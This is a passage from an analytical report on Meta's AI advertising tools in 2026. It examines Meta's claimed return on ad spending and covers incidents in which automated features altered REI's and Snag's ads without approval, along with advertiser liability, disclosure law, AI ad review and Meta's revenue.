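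If a customer buys $90 shoes and pays $15 for shipping and tax, counting the full $105 makes the return look 17% higher. The 2022 experiment measured purchases on advertisers' own websites, so the allegation does not apply to it directly. But a pixel that reports the checkout total would have a similar effect. It would inflate the $4.13, though it could explain the 25% rise only if more websites reported totals in 2026 than in 2022.

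### From revenue to profit

The $4.13, which TechRadar's headline called a "staggering" return on investment, is revenue, and the advertiser still has to pay for the goods. To break even, the advertiser needs a gross margin (the share of the price left after the cost of the goods) of 1 ÷ 4.13, or about 24%.

The lamp shop makes $20 on each $48 lamp, a margin of 42%. At the average return, a dollar of advertising would bring in $1.72 of gross profit, leaving 72 cents after paying for the ad. A grocer with a 20% margin would get 83 cents back and lose 17 cents.

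Many advertisers earn less than the average. Tadelis and colleagues divided the advertisers in the 2022 experiment into fifths according to how much they had spent on Meta's ads in the past:

| | Extra revenue per dollar of ads | Gross margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth, 2022 | Under $1 | Over 100% |
| Middle three fifths, 2022 | About $2 | About 50% |
| Highest fifth, 2022 | Over $3 | Under 33% |
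| Overall estimate, 2022 | $3.31 | 30% |
| Overall estimate, 2026 | $4.13 | 24% |

The overall estimate for 2022 is close to that of the highest fifth because the calculation gives more weight to campaigns that spend more. The $3.31 is therefore the average revenue per dollar spent across all campaigns, and a typical advertiser earned closer to $2 per dollar.

The lamp shop needs $2.40 in revenue per dollar of ads to break even, so it would have lost money at the typical return in 2022. If that return has also risen by 25%, to $2.50, the shop would now make about 4 cents on each dollar of ads. A shop in the lowest fifth would have lost money in 2022 even if its goods had cost nothing, unless the ads also brought in sales later or offline.

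An advertiser that does average $4.13 in revenue per dollar of ads still can't tell from that average whether to raise its budget. Suppose its first $100 of ads brings in $600 and its second $100 brings in $226, for a total of $826, or $4.13 per dollar. At a gross margin of 30%, the first $100 produces $180 in gross profit, a gain of $80. The second produces $67.80, a loss of $32.20. The advertiser would make more money by cutting its budget in half, even though its average return is well above the break-even point of $3.33.

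In the 2022 experiment, alongside the main groups, Meta gave one set of people 20% more of the ad budget than usual and another set 20% less. Tadelis and colleagues used these two sets mainly to check their overall estimate. Comparing the sets would also show what an additional dollar of ads earns, which would be more useful than the overall estimate to an owner deciding next month's budget.

### Europe, jobs and the wider economy

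Meta publishes similar figures for Europe. Matras (2025), in *Meta's Personalized Ads Boost Europe's Economy*, reported that in 2024 each euro spent on Meta's ads in the EU brought advertisers €3.98. In June 2026 she told The Media Leader that the return was €4.17, and that €160 billion of economic activity in Europe depended on Meta's platforms.

The €160 billion probably measures something different from the €213 billion that Meta linked to its platforms in the EU alone in 2024. The new total may cover only European advertisers' extra revenue, since dividing it by 4.17 gives about €38 billion, a plausible amount for them to spend with Meta in a year. The earlier total also included effects on the rest of the economy, which Meta estimated using Eurostat data.

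The same step makes a large difference in the American figures. *Meta leans more heavily in to AI* (The Media Leader, 2024) reported that ads on Meta brought American brands about $180 billion in revenue. *Over Half a Trillion Dollars, 3.4 Million U.S. Jobs* (Kaplan, 2025) then used government estimates of how spending in one industry affects others to link Meta's ads to nearly $550 billion in economic activity in 2024.

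These totals are much less well supported than the returns they are calculated from. The experiment removes one advertiser's ads while everyone else's keep running. When Meta withholds the lamp shop's ad, the viewer sees the runner-up's ad instead and may buy a lamp from a rival. The experiment correctly counts that lost sale toward the value of the shop's advertising. But if both shops advertise mainly to win customers from each other, adding up their gains includes sales that the economy would have had anyway.

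The totals are also politically useful to Meta. Matras presented the European study as a warning about EU rules that restrict personalized ads, and Tadelis and colleagues ended their paper by pointing out that limits on data sharing impose costs on businesses.

### Did AI cause the 25% rise?

Meta attributes most of the increase since 2022 to AI, according to EMARKETER. AI very likely contributed, since better ranking models have repeatedly raised conversions in Meta's own A/B tests. But other things also changed between April 2022 and April 2026, and comparing two averages cannot separate their effects from AI's.

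About half of the increase had occurred by June 2024, when the American return had reached $3.71. At that point, Meta had not yet announced Andromeda, its new retrieval system, and its first generative ad tools were less than a year old. Those tools can therefore explain little of the first half of the increase, though they may have contributed to the rest.

Higher product prices could account for some of the increase. Suppose the lamp shop needed $14.50 of advertising per extra sale in 2022, when the lamp cost $48, for a return of $3.31. If the lamp's price rises to $54 and the advertising cost stays the same, the return becomes $3.72 without any improvement in the ads. General inflation does not have this effect if it raises the cost of advertising by the same proportion. PPC Land reported that Meta's average price per ad rose 12% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so rising product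 prices are probably not the main explanation.

Better record-keeping could explain some of the increase Meta reported. The 2022 experiment took place a year after Apple began requiring apps to ask permission to track users. Tadelis's slides give an opt-out rate of 60% for American retail ads in August 2023. Meta's records miss some purchases, but a shop can recover part of them by sending Meta sales data directly from its own server. If Meta recorded 80% of sales in 2022 and 90% in 2026, the measured return would rise by 12.5%, half of the reported increase, even if the ads sold no more than before.

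Apple's rule also made the ads less effective, so 2022 may be an unusually low starting point. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, who used the same experimental set-up, estimated that losing data from outside Meta's apps would raise the median cost of an extra customer from $38.16 to $49.93. Part of the 25% may therefore be effectiveness that the ads had lost and regained. AI could still be responsible for that recovery, since one purpose of the new models was to make better predictions from less data.

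The mix of advertisers has probably changed as well. In the 2022 data, advertisers who seldom adjusted their campaigns and collected little data were 31% as likely to be advertising eight months later as those who did a lot of both. When advertisers with poor returns leave, the average return rises. According to Tadelis's slides, net departures were 43% higher in the American industries most affected by Apple's rule, mainly among small businesses.

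Small advertisers spend little, so their departure alone would barely change an average weighted by spending. A shift in spending among large advertisers could change it more. If weak campaigns return $2 per dollar and strong ones $4.50, raising the strong campaigns' share of spending from 52% to 65% lifts the average from $3.30 to about $3.63, a 10% increase, even if no campaign improves.

The two weeks also differed in that the 2022 experiment ended on Easter Sunday, while the 2026 study began eight days after Easter. The holiday could have raised or lowered the 2022 return, and adding more campaigns from the same week would not remove its effect. The 2022 experiment covered only the United States, so the comparison assumes that Meta used American campaigns in 2026.

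Returns in Europe rose by about 5% between 2024 and 2026, from €3.98 to €4.17, while the headline return rose by 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13. Meta presumably uses much the same models in both places, so the gains would probably be closer if AI were the only influence. Something besides the models therefore affects the figure. European limits on personalized ads might have held returns back, or "Europe" in the interview might cover more countries than the EU.

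To measure AI's contribution directly, Meta could keep a small random group of people on its old ranking models and withhold ads from part of that group. It could then compare incremental sales under the old and new systems in the same week. Meta already runs both kinds of experiment.

### Returns on Advantage+

Kaplan's second figure for 2024 seems to link the gains more closely to AI. Advertisers who used Meta's new AI tools earned $4.52 in revenue per dollar of ads, 22% more than the $3.71 average for all American advertisers. He wrote that the tools "drive" this improvement.

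The method he cites involves choosing at random which people can see an ad. Unless Meta also chose at random which advertisers got the tools, the better results may partly reflect who decided to use them. In 2022, advertisers with above-median past spending earned more than twice as much per dollar as the rest. If such advertisers were also quicker to adopt the new tools, adopters would have had higher returns even without the tools.

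Later results suggest that this was part of the explanation. By the end of June 2025, Meta had made Advantage+ the default for sales and app campaigns. If the tools raised every advertiser's return by 22%, the average should have moved from $3.71 towards $4.52, even without further improvements to the models. In April 2026 it was $4.13. This is not conclusive, because advertisers can turn off the default and rising ad prices may have reduced returns.

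Outside evidence also favours Advantage+, but has a similar weakness. WARC, an advertising research company, reported in May 2026 that brands using Advantage+ had a 41% higher "blended" return on ad spend than brands running manual campaigns. Brands using Advantage+ also paid 17% less to acquire a new customer, according to The Brandberries' *Meta To Earn $240bn From Advertising In 2026* (2026).

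A blended return is normally a company's total revenue divided by its total ad spending. If the lamp shop spends $10,000 on ads and takes in $30,000, its blended return is 3. If a magazine then recommends the lamp and brings in another $12,300, the return rises by 41% although the ads have not changed. Brands that choose Advantage+ may also differ from brands that do not. An incrementality test would have to randomly assign campaigns to Advantage+ or manual buying and give each type its own control group.

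WARC's report also credits a Meta model from late 2025 with a 24% increase in incremental conversions "through improved attribution". Better attribution can raise sales if Meta uses the results to choose who sees the ads, but otherwise it only changes how many sales are credited to the ads. The report also includes a smaller figure from Fospha, a marketing measurement company, which found that the cost per purchase on Meta fell by 4.5% in a year.

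In the 2022 experiment, campaigns that let Meta's algorithm look beyond the advertiser's chosen audience had lower incremental returns than campaigns that did not. Older campaigns did better than new ones mainly when advertisers had updated them often. Tadelis and colleagues concluded that advertisers' learning improved campaigns more than the algorithm's learning did.

This comparison was not randomized either, and struggling advertisers may have been more eager to try a wider audience. It also concerns a feature that predates most of Meta's current models. Still, it is a reason to ask for a proper test of the claim that advertisers get better results by leaving more decisions to Meta.

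### Do generated ads sell?

None of these figures measures generated ads separately. The $4.13 covers all kinds of creative, and the case for generated ads rests more on claims like those in Alex Schultz's LinkedIn essay. He claimed that experienced creatives could not tell generated ads from human-made ones. According to PPC Land, he also wrote that companies Meta considers "AI native" were increasing their ad spending faster than their peers.

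Faster spending is good for Meta, but it does not show that the ads are profitable for advertisers. Companies that build their business around AI may be younger and growing faster, in which case they would spend more on advertising whether or not AI made the images.

Meta has an internal score for how good an ad looks, which takes account of faults such as blurriness. In their 2022 experiment, Tadelis and colleagues found that experienced advertisers had higher scores, but they did not examine whether better-looking ads brought in more revenue. An attractive picture of the lamp on a desk may sell fewer lamps than a plain one that shows how bright the lamp is.

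Meta's AdLlama experiment came closer to a useful test because it assigned a text tool to advertisers at random, but it measured clicks and compared two AI models. Meta could give the creative workspace to a random half of the advertisers who want it, then withhold each advertiser's ads from a small control group of users. The difference in incremental revenue per ad dollar between the two halves would measure what the workspace adds. Because each advertiser would have its own control group, divergent delivery would not spoil the comparison.

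## 2026: ads altered by AI without the advertiser's approval

In mid-June 2026 REI, an American cooperative that sells outdoor gear, ran an Instagram ad showing a bicycle with a second set of handlebars sticking out of the saddle. The bicycle came from Van Rysel, a French cycling brand that REI stocks. According to PPC Land (2026), Van Rysel had supplied a photograph of a woman standing beside the bicycle, and Meta's software altered it after REI uploaded it.

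The picture also had illegible lettering on the frame, a missing crank arm, and disc brakes on the wrong side of the wheel. The cycling site Singletracks noticed that the chain seemed to be on the wrong side too. Neither REI nor Meta named the feature responsible. Image expansion and background generation are supposed to leave the product unchanged, but these errors were in the middle of the bicycle, so the software probably redrew most of the picture.

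The ad stayed up for about a week, and at first people blamed REI. PetaPixel's *Cycling Brand is Mocked Over AI Image of Handlebars* quoted a Reddit user who was sure that "not a single human" had looked at the image before REI posted it. Another Reddit post accusing REI of using "AI slop" and not caring about the environment got nearly 960 upvotes.

On 22 June REI removed the ad and told Fast Company that Meta had "auto-enrolled" the company in an AI personalization tool, which had altered a vendor's image in some of its ads. REI said it had since opted out. Amity Rockwell, whom Van Rysel had hired for the photo shoot, wrote, "So why are they AI deep frying the images?" She added that the tool had changed her face as well as the product. According to TechSpot, Van Rysel confirmed that the original image came from its shoot and said it had not made any later version.

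Shopifreaks' *REI gets roasted over an Instagram ad* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment. The claim that Meta switched the feature on without REI asking for it (auto-enrolment) therefore rests on REI's word, but other advertisers' experiences make it plausible.

### Where the switches are

An advertiser who wants Meta to leave its ads alone has to check at least three places:

| Place | What the advertiser can switch off there |
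|---|---|
| Each ad | Individual Advantage+ features, such as generated backgrounds and image expansion |
| The ad account's settings | Tests of new AI features on a small share of impressions |
| Commerce Manager, where shops manage their catalogues | Discounts that Meta finds on the shop's website and adds to its ads |

The first set of switches looks fairly safe for ads made with outside software. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, a guide for developers, lists 20 features and marks only one, which fits images to different placements, as on by default. If a developer switches on a feature that generates material with AI, the software must create the ad paused so that the advertiser can preview it first.

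Susan Harangi of the Australian agency Edge Marketing said Meta applies a number of enhancements in Ads Manager unless the agency opts out, in Gray (2026), *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*. She had also found enhancements switched on in ads that her agency launched before those features existed. An advertiser could therefore check every setting when approving an ad and still find a new one active months later.

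Settings can also change when an advertiser copies an ad. Meghan Kelly, who runs the agency Formada Social, wrote on LinkedIn that AI features "re-enable themselves" when her staff duplicate approved ads, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). Advertisers often copy a successful ad to reuse it in a new campaign.

The third switch attracted attention in November 2026, after the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen found that Meta could take an offer from a shop's website and show it in a copy of the shop's ad, even though the shop had turned promotions off in the original. In *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, Hutchinson (2026) reported that Van der Hallen advised changing the setting in Commerce Manager. Suppose the lamp shop's website offers 20% off to newsletter subscribers, and an ad shows the offer to everyone. The owner can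 either honour it, which cuts her profit on each lamp from $20 to $10.40, or turn away customers who clicked on her ad.

### Snag and the 5% claim

The British tights brand Snag complained before REI did. Its chief executive, Brie Read, described the problem in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, a February 2026 article in the fashion publication Glossy (Parisi, 2026). According to the article, Snag never uses generative AI in its ads, but its customers had begun complaining about strange ads. One showed a woman with three legs. Others made larger models thinner or replaced Black models with white women, which was especially damaging for a brand known for its inclusive casting.

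Read said that Meta was using AI to alter 5% of each advertiser's ads, even though Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could find. The figure probably comes from the account-level test setting. Loomer (2024), in *Test New AI Generation Features in Ads Manager*, quoted Meta's description of the setting: "We may show fewer than 5% of your ad impressions with new enhancements."

If Meta alters up to 5% of impressions, rather than 5% of ads, a few viewers of any ad may see a different picture, and Snag's staff may not find the altered versions by looking through the account. Even at the full 5%, with alterations spread at random, an employee who saw ten of the brand's ads would have about a 60% chance of seeing only normal ones. Customers together see far more of the ads, so it makes sense that they noticed first.

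The test seems to have changed since Loomer described it. In 2024 advertisers had to tick a box to join, and Meta's text limited the test to those who had already accepted all the Advantage+ creative enhancements. In April 2026, Meta's spokesperson Simone Levien told Marketing Brew that advertisers "can opt out of" the test in their account settings. Meta's 2024 text also treated the test as separate from an advertiser's other creative preferences, so Snag may have switched off every feature in its ads while the account-level test stayed on. A setting may also have switched itself back on, as Kelly described.

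Accounts of Meta's reply to Snag differ. Read told Glossy that Meta had contacted her and said the feature was now off for all advertisers. Marketing Brew later reported that Meta turned off AI testing for Snag's account at the company's request. Levien spoke of the tests in the present tense in April, so Meta had either restarted them or had only switched off one feature.

Snag is the only advertiser Parisi names as having had its ads altered by Meta without approval, although he mentions similar complaints on Reddit. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an agency that works with brands such as Kiehl's and Maybelline, told him she had seen no other cases of generated ads running without consent. But she confirmed that many AI features are on by default and that advertisers "have to manually uncheck a lot of tiny menus".

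### Business Insider's interviews

In July 2026 Business Insider published interviews with eight advertisers and agency executives. All eight said that fixing problems caused by Meta's AI had become routine, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. Their examples fall into two groups, which some of the coverage did not distinguish.

Some of the bad images were only suggestions. Meta proposed turning a client's pyjama dress into a shirt and trousers, and adding men to an ad for a women's networking group in Montana. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?* describes the networking image as an ad Meta ran, but The Next Web and EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* describe it as a recommendation. A bad recommendation wastes an advertiser's time, but the advertiser can reject it before anyone else sees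 it.

Other altered images reached the public. Around Valentine's Day, Meta's AI garbled the text and warped the products in a campaign that the marketer Abigail Hogue had photographed herself. Friends accused her of posting AI slop. She asked for a refund but had not received one weeks later.

Several agencies also blamed a bug that turned on AI features which should have been off. One executive said it had affected most of the agency's 15 clients on Meta. Another said a Meta representative had offered to check the agency's ads by hand before a big launch. If these accounts are right, some unwanted changes come from faulty software, and advertisers could not have prevented them by choosing the right settings.

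Eight interviews are too few to show how often this happens. Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, told Gray that problems did not occur in every campaign but were common enough that his staff now routinely check for them. The usual faults were mundane, such as a crop that hid a disclaimer or a rewritten sentence that changed the terms of an offer.

### The case for switching features on by default

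Levien defended the tests by saying that they use a small share of impressions and "help improve performance for businesses". This defence has some merit, because many small advertisers have nobody to go through a list of 20 features and would probably never use a helpful one that was off by default. If altered ads do sell more on average, as Meta's estimates suggest, small shops lose sales when the features are off by default.

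Testing also works better when many advertisers take part. If the lamp shop buys 10,000 impressions and sells lamps to 1% of viewers, fewer than 500 impressions would carry a test feature, and they would produce about five sales, far too few for the owner to learn anything from. Meta can combine results from thousands of shops to find out whether the feature works in general. Some advertisers are content to take part. Loomer switched on all four test features available to him in 2024, though he advised people with sensitive clients to consider leaving them off.

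Edge Marketing's own test shows how little one advertiser can learn alone. For an online shop, it ran an ad with an AI-generated background against the original. Over a month, the AI version made five sales and the original made none, but Meta had spent twice as much on the AI version. If the two ads were equally effective, each sale would have had about a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI version, and all five would have come from it about 13% of the time. Harangi did not draw a broad conclusion from the test.

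The argument for defaults relies on average results, which leave out the damage REI and Snag complained about. The tests count a click from someone who only wants to look at a ridiculous bicycle, but they don't record a customer who stops trusting Snag. Meta benefits from the average gain across millions of advertisers, while the harm from a bad picture falls on one company. Snag was considering moving some of its advertising elsewhere. But Jessica Gleim, the consultant with the pyjama client, still called Meta "the best platform", and advertisers who agree with her give Meta little financial reason to change its defaults.

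Concern for small advertisers is also a weak reason for skipping a preview. Meta could switch a feature on by default and still hold the altered picture until the advertiser approves it, as it already requires outside software to do. Some small shops would never respond, and their original pictures would keep running. Changes such as brightness and cropping are less risky and could stay automatic, although Gold's example of the hidden disclaimer shows that even a crop can cause trouble.

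### Would the June tools have prevented the REI ad?

Brand memory would probably not have helped, because a bicycle with two sets of handlebars can still match a brand's look and tone.

The approval workflow might have helped, but only if Meta sent its own automatic alterations through it. In that case, anyone at REI or Van Rysel would have spotted the second set of handlebars immediately. Without that step, REI's staff would have approved the real photograph and had no reason to expect another version, since REI said it had never signed up for the feature that altered its ad.

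Letting advertisers stop the AI from changing the product would address the problem more directly. Since August 2025 advertisers have been able to list words that Meta's text generator must not use, but PPC Land found no equivalent for pictures. David Halter of the agency group Dentsu asked for one, telling Gray that clients need to protect "non-negotiable brand and product assets". Meta could also use software to compare the original photo with the altered one and hold back any version in which the product has changed.

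Approval takes time, which reduces one of the tools' main benefits. Checking 150 combinations of pictures and text at 20 seconds each would take the lamp shop's owner 50 minutes. Gold and Halter both complained that their agencies spent the time saved in production on checking.

### Who is responsible for a misleading ad

Under Meta's terms, the advertiser is responsible for ads altered by AI. TechSpot quotes Meta's warning that its generative tools may produce material that is "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading, offensive, and/or inappropriate", and advertisers have to check it before their ads run. A Meta spokesperson also told Business Insider that the advertiser is responsible. Meta's wider advertising policies, which ConductAtlas reproduces, make advertisers responsible for complying with the law.

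That rule is fair for pictures the advertiser can see, but advertisers in one Meta test could not do the checking that Meta's terms required. The test placed phrases from an ad's text on the picture, and Meta stated that previews would "not be available before the ads are published", according to Jon Loomer Digital's *Test AI-Generated Features Using Text Extraction*.

American law begins with a similar principle. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats an ad as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the advertiser didn't intend to mislead anyone. Cohley, a marketing company, summarizes the FTC's long-standing principle as holding advertisers responsible for the claims they spread. An advertiser could therefore be liable for a picture it never saw, although a regulator might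 well consider the circumstances.

The REI picture, which showed a bicycle with handlebars on its saddle, may have been too absurd to deceive anyone. A less obvious error is more dangerous because customers could easily believe it. If Meta's software showed the $48 lamp with a brass base instead of a plastic one, the owner might not notice until customers started returning their lamps.

Meta might also be liable, but that is less settled. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for material that other people provide. Van Rysel provided the photograph, but Meta's software added the handlebars, so Meta would have a harder time arguing that someone else provided the finished picture.

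### What needs a label

In 2024, Meta began labelling ads made with its own generative tools, according to Meta (2025). The label, "AI info", appears on a screen that viewers reach through the ad's three-dot menu, and sometimes also next to the word "Sponsored". Meta does not label minor changes such as resizing and colour correction, and warns that some ads made with its tools will have no label during the rollout.

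From 1 June 2026, Meta also planned to detect and label material made with other companies' AI tools, according to Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. Political advertisers must disclose certain realistic AI-made or altered material themselves, and Meta rejects ads that break this rule. In June, Jon Loomer Digital's *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More* reported a checkbox for AI disclosures in Ads Manager.

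New York has gone further for ads that show invented people. A law signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in June 2026 requires a conspicuous disclosure when an ad contains a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure who looks human but is not recognizable as any real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law applies to whoever produces or creates the ad, but only if they actually know it contains such a figure.

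The REI ad would probably fall outside this law, because people could recognize Rockwell. An ad in which AI had replaced one of Snag's models with an invented woman fits the definition better, but Snag would have a good defence because it did not know about the replacement. Meta's liability is harder to predict, since a court would have to decide whether Meta had created the ad and what counts as knowledge when software makes the change.

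In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for the company that provides an AI system and the business that uses it. The provider must mark generated material so that software can detect it, unless the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the original. The business must disclose "deep fakes", which include realistic but false pictures of existing objects as well as people. A convincing picture of the lamp with a brass base could count as one.

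These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marking. The Act places the duty to disclose on whoever uses the system "under its authority". A retailer that chose to generate a background clearly fits that description, but one whose settings Meta had changed could argue that Meta was the user.

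### AI and ad review

Meta also reviews ads against its own rules before and after they run, and it is handing more of that work to AI. On 25 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that large language models had already taken over about half of the requests Meta used to send to human reviewers. The report is also the source of a widely repeated figure of 90%. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), AI would handle that share of moderation tasks by the end of the year only for certain types of content. The plan covers ads as well as posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

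Automated systems already did much of the reviewing, so the change mainly affects the cases that Meta used to pass to people. Meta says the new systems work better. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reported that they reduced views of ads with scams and other violations by 7% in early tests. In November, Meta told the Guardian that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations.

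Some of Meta's employees disagreed. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), one told the Guardian that the change had been "really a mess", and others said that the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English. They also said that people whose posts Meta had wrongly removed now found it harder to get help. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall while fewer employees are left to correct them.

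Better review might not have stopped the REI ad. A reviewer looking for scams and banned products has little reason to check the number of handlebars, and one who sees only the finished ad cannot tell that the lettering on the frame has changed.

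## July to December 2026: rollout, revenue and cost

Meta extended its AI tools in the second half of 2026 despite complaints about altered ads. In June, only selected advertisers had access to the creative workspace. On 29 July, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "rolling out" its end-to-end creative tools, according to Meta's transcript of the call.

In October Meta expanded Ads Creative Studio, which uses ad results and audience information to show which parts of an ad are working, according to *Meta廣告週秀AI行銷新招 智慧工具包辦廣告製作與購物* (葉, 2026). Meta had described the creative workspace in much the same way, so the Studio is probably the same product under a new name. If so, at least part of the workspace was by then available beyond the first testers.

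By then, any advertiser or agency could use Meta's AI to turn still images into video ads, 葉 reports. In the Studio, marketers can also make several versions of one video by changing the audio, clip length, captions or final scene, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026).

It is unclear whether Meta had fulfilled two other June promises by early December. Susan Li said in July that Meta was building the new creative tool with agency integrations "from day one", so that agencies could use it inside their own systems. That is consistent with the WPP pilot, but the work was unfinished at the time. Meta had also promised the Creator Marketing Hub for later in 2026.

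### The assistant learns to act

On 6 October, at Advertising Week in New York, Meta expanded what its business assistant in Ads Manager can do. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, reported that the assistant now takes account of what an advertiser tried last quarter, its busy and quiet seasons, and the goals it has described. The assistant can also generate creative, update targeting and change a budget. If the lamp shop's owner types that she wants to reach more students before term starts, it can make those changes instead of only advising her.

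Advertisers can create whole campaigns through conversation and describe an audience in ordinary language, according to Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026). Meta also plans to let them schedule tasks such as alerts or regular performance reports. For advertisers who prefer another company's AI assistant, Meta expanded the MCP server that connects such assistants to its ad system.

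Meta is still testing a feature that lets brands upload their strategy and brand voice guidelines. This could help a new shop, which has no past ads for brand memory to learn from.

Agencies object that Meta both sells the ads and advises on them, and that objection is stronger when Meta's assistant also controls budgets. A business owner has to decide whether she trusts Meta's software to recommend spending less.

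According to Meta's own figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), advertisers who used the assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion and increased their ad spending by 9%, compared with similar businesses that did not use them. These numbers do not quite fit together. If a lamp shop got 200 sales for $3,200, or $16 each, 5% more sales at the same cost per sale would bring its spending to $3,360. Spending 9% more would bring it to $3,488, or $16.61 per sale. The 9% may include campaigns with other goals or come from a different group of advertisers.

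The comparison with "similar businesses" also suggests that Meta matched advertisers instead of assigning the recommendations at random. A shop that is about to expand has more reason both to ask for advice and to spend.

### Sales inside the chat

Meta also wants customers to buy without leaving its apps. 葉 reports that in October it was testing checkout for Shopify products inside Business Agent conversations on Messenger, and checkout in its Meta AI app with the payment companies Adyen, PayPal and Stripe. Meta can record sales made inside its apps without relying on the shop's pixel, which would recover some of the information it lost to Apple's privacy rule.

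Li's main example of the Business Agent in July was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company. Movida's daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher over one month than in the same period a year earlier, and the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. The resolution rate is good evidence that the agent saves staff time. The increase in bookings could come partly from customers who used to book by phone or on the website, and from any growth in Movida's business over the year.

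Zuckerberg expects more of these products to be priced like ads, with businesses paying only when Meta gets results for them, although some of those results would have happened anyway.

### Muse Image and Muse Video

Muse is Meta's name for a family of AI models and some of the products that use them. Meta introduced Muse Image, an image generator, in early July and immediately promoted it to advertisers, claiming that it "understands complex creative briefs the way a designer would" (Hutchinson, *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers*, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite* (2026) reported that Meta would soon build the model into Advantage+. Engage's *Meta presenta Muse Image* (2026) said this was expected within weeks and that Muse Video was still to come.

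At the end of July, Zuckerberg said that Muse Image could analyse pictures, improve its own work and produce better variations of an ad. He added that Meta was getting "great feedback", so some advertisers had probably tried it. But Li described the rollout as still to come. These statements suggest that Meta planned to use Muse Image widely in ads and had begun to test it, but they don't establish that most advertisers' generated pictures now come from it.

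The evidence for Muse Video is weaker. Zuckerberg mentioned the model on the July call but left it out when he listed what Meta had shipped in the previous month. The video tools available in October are not conclusive evidence either, because Meta was already generating video ads before it had any Muse models.

Meta has also used its AI to help small businesses outside Ads Manager. In August it released a Mac app that shows businesses that use its ad tools what is working and helps them tailor their messages, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). In September it began offering small businesses Muse agent tools that connect to partners' apps, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (2026).

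### Nine million businesses and $75 billion

By July, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI creative tools. The total for advertisers of all sizes had passed 8 million in April. Li said that use of image generation had more than doubled during the second quarter, but did not give the number of users.

She also put the annual revenue run rate of Advantage+'s end-to-end products above $75 billion. Meta's ad revenue for the quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $237 billion a year, so nearly a third of it came through these products. The January 2025 figure of more than $20 billion covered only shopping campaigns. The new figure probably covers more products, so the increase overstates how fast any one of them grew.

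The run rate also includes money that Meta would have earned without the tools. If the lamp shop moves its entire $3,000 monthly budget from manual campaigns to Advantage+, the run rate rises by $36,000, but Meta earns nothing extra. If the shop then raises its budget by 10%, it contributes $39,600 to the run rate. Only $3,600 of that is new money, and the owner might have increased her budget anyway. Meta made Advantage+ the default for sales and app campaigns in 2025, so a good deal of the $75 billion probably comes from budgets that moved over in this way.

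### More ads at higher prices

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising revenue also grew 26%, to $63.06 billion, about 98% of the total. EconoTimes reported that ad impressions rose 10% and the average price per ad rose 14%.

Together, these rates imply revenue growth of about 25%. If Meta sold 100 impressions at $1 each last year and 110 at $1.14 each this year, its revenue would rise from $100 to $125.40. The extra impressions would add $10 at the old price, the higher price would add $14 on the original 100 impressions, and charging the higher price for the extra ten would add the remaining $1.40. Rounding in the published rates can account for the difference from 26%.

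Over the past year, price has taken over from volume as the larger source of growth:

| Quarter | Impressions | Average price per ad | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | +18% | +6% | +25% |
| April to June 2026 | +14% | +12% | +28% |
| July to September 2026 | +10% | +14% | +25% |

The first row uses Meta's results for 2025. It matters to advertisers why the price is rising. In the auction between the lamp shop and the tea seller, the tea seller won and paid $0.20 per impression. Three different changes could each raise that price by 14%:

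| Case | Price per impression | Tea seller's purchase rate | Cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $0.20 | 2% | $10.00 |
| Both ads become 14% more likely to produce a sale | $0.228 | 2.28% | $10.00 |
| A new bidder enters with a score of $0.228 | $0.228 | 2% | $11.40 |
| Both shops are abroad, and their currency rises 14% against the dollar | $0.228 | 2% | $11.40 |

When both ads improve, the tea seller pays more for each impression but no more for each sale. When a new competitor arrives, it pays more for the same result. The currency change doesn't raise the price it pays in its own currency, although Meta reports a higher price in dollars.

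Li attributed the second quarter's 12% rise in the average price per ad to better ad performance, a stronger economy than a year earlier and exchange rates. Growth in impressions in places where ads are cheap limited the increase.

The half-year totals from Meta (2026) imply that ad revenue grew 33% in the first quarter, or 29% without currency effects. In the second quarter it grew 27%, or 26% without them. Meta expected exchange rates to reduce third-quarter revenue growth by about a percentage point. If that forecast was right, exchange rates lowered the average price in dollars, so something else caused the 14% rise.

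Better results and tougher competition are both plausible causes, and the average price doesn't show how much each contributed. The average cost per conversion would help, because competition raises it but better results don't necessarily. Meta said its AI systems had helped revenue but did not specify how much of the increase they had caused, according to EconoTimes.

### Legal charges and AI costs

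Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, halved from 40% to 20% in the third quarter. Much of the fall had nothing to do with AI. In August Meta reached an agreement with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media, and it recorded a charge of $9.89 billion. Removing that charge gives a different picture:

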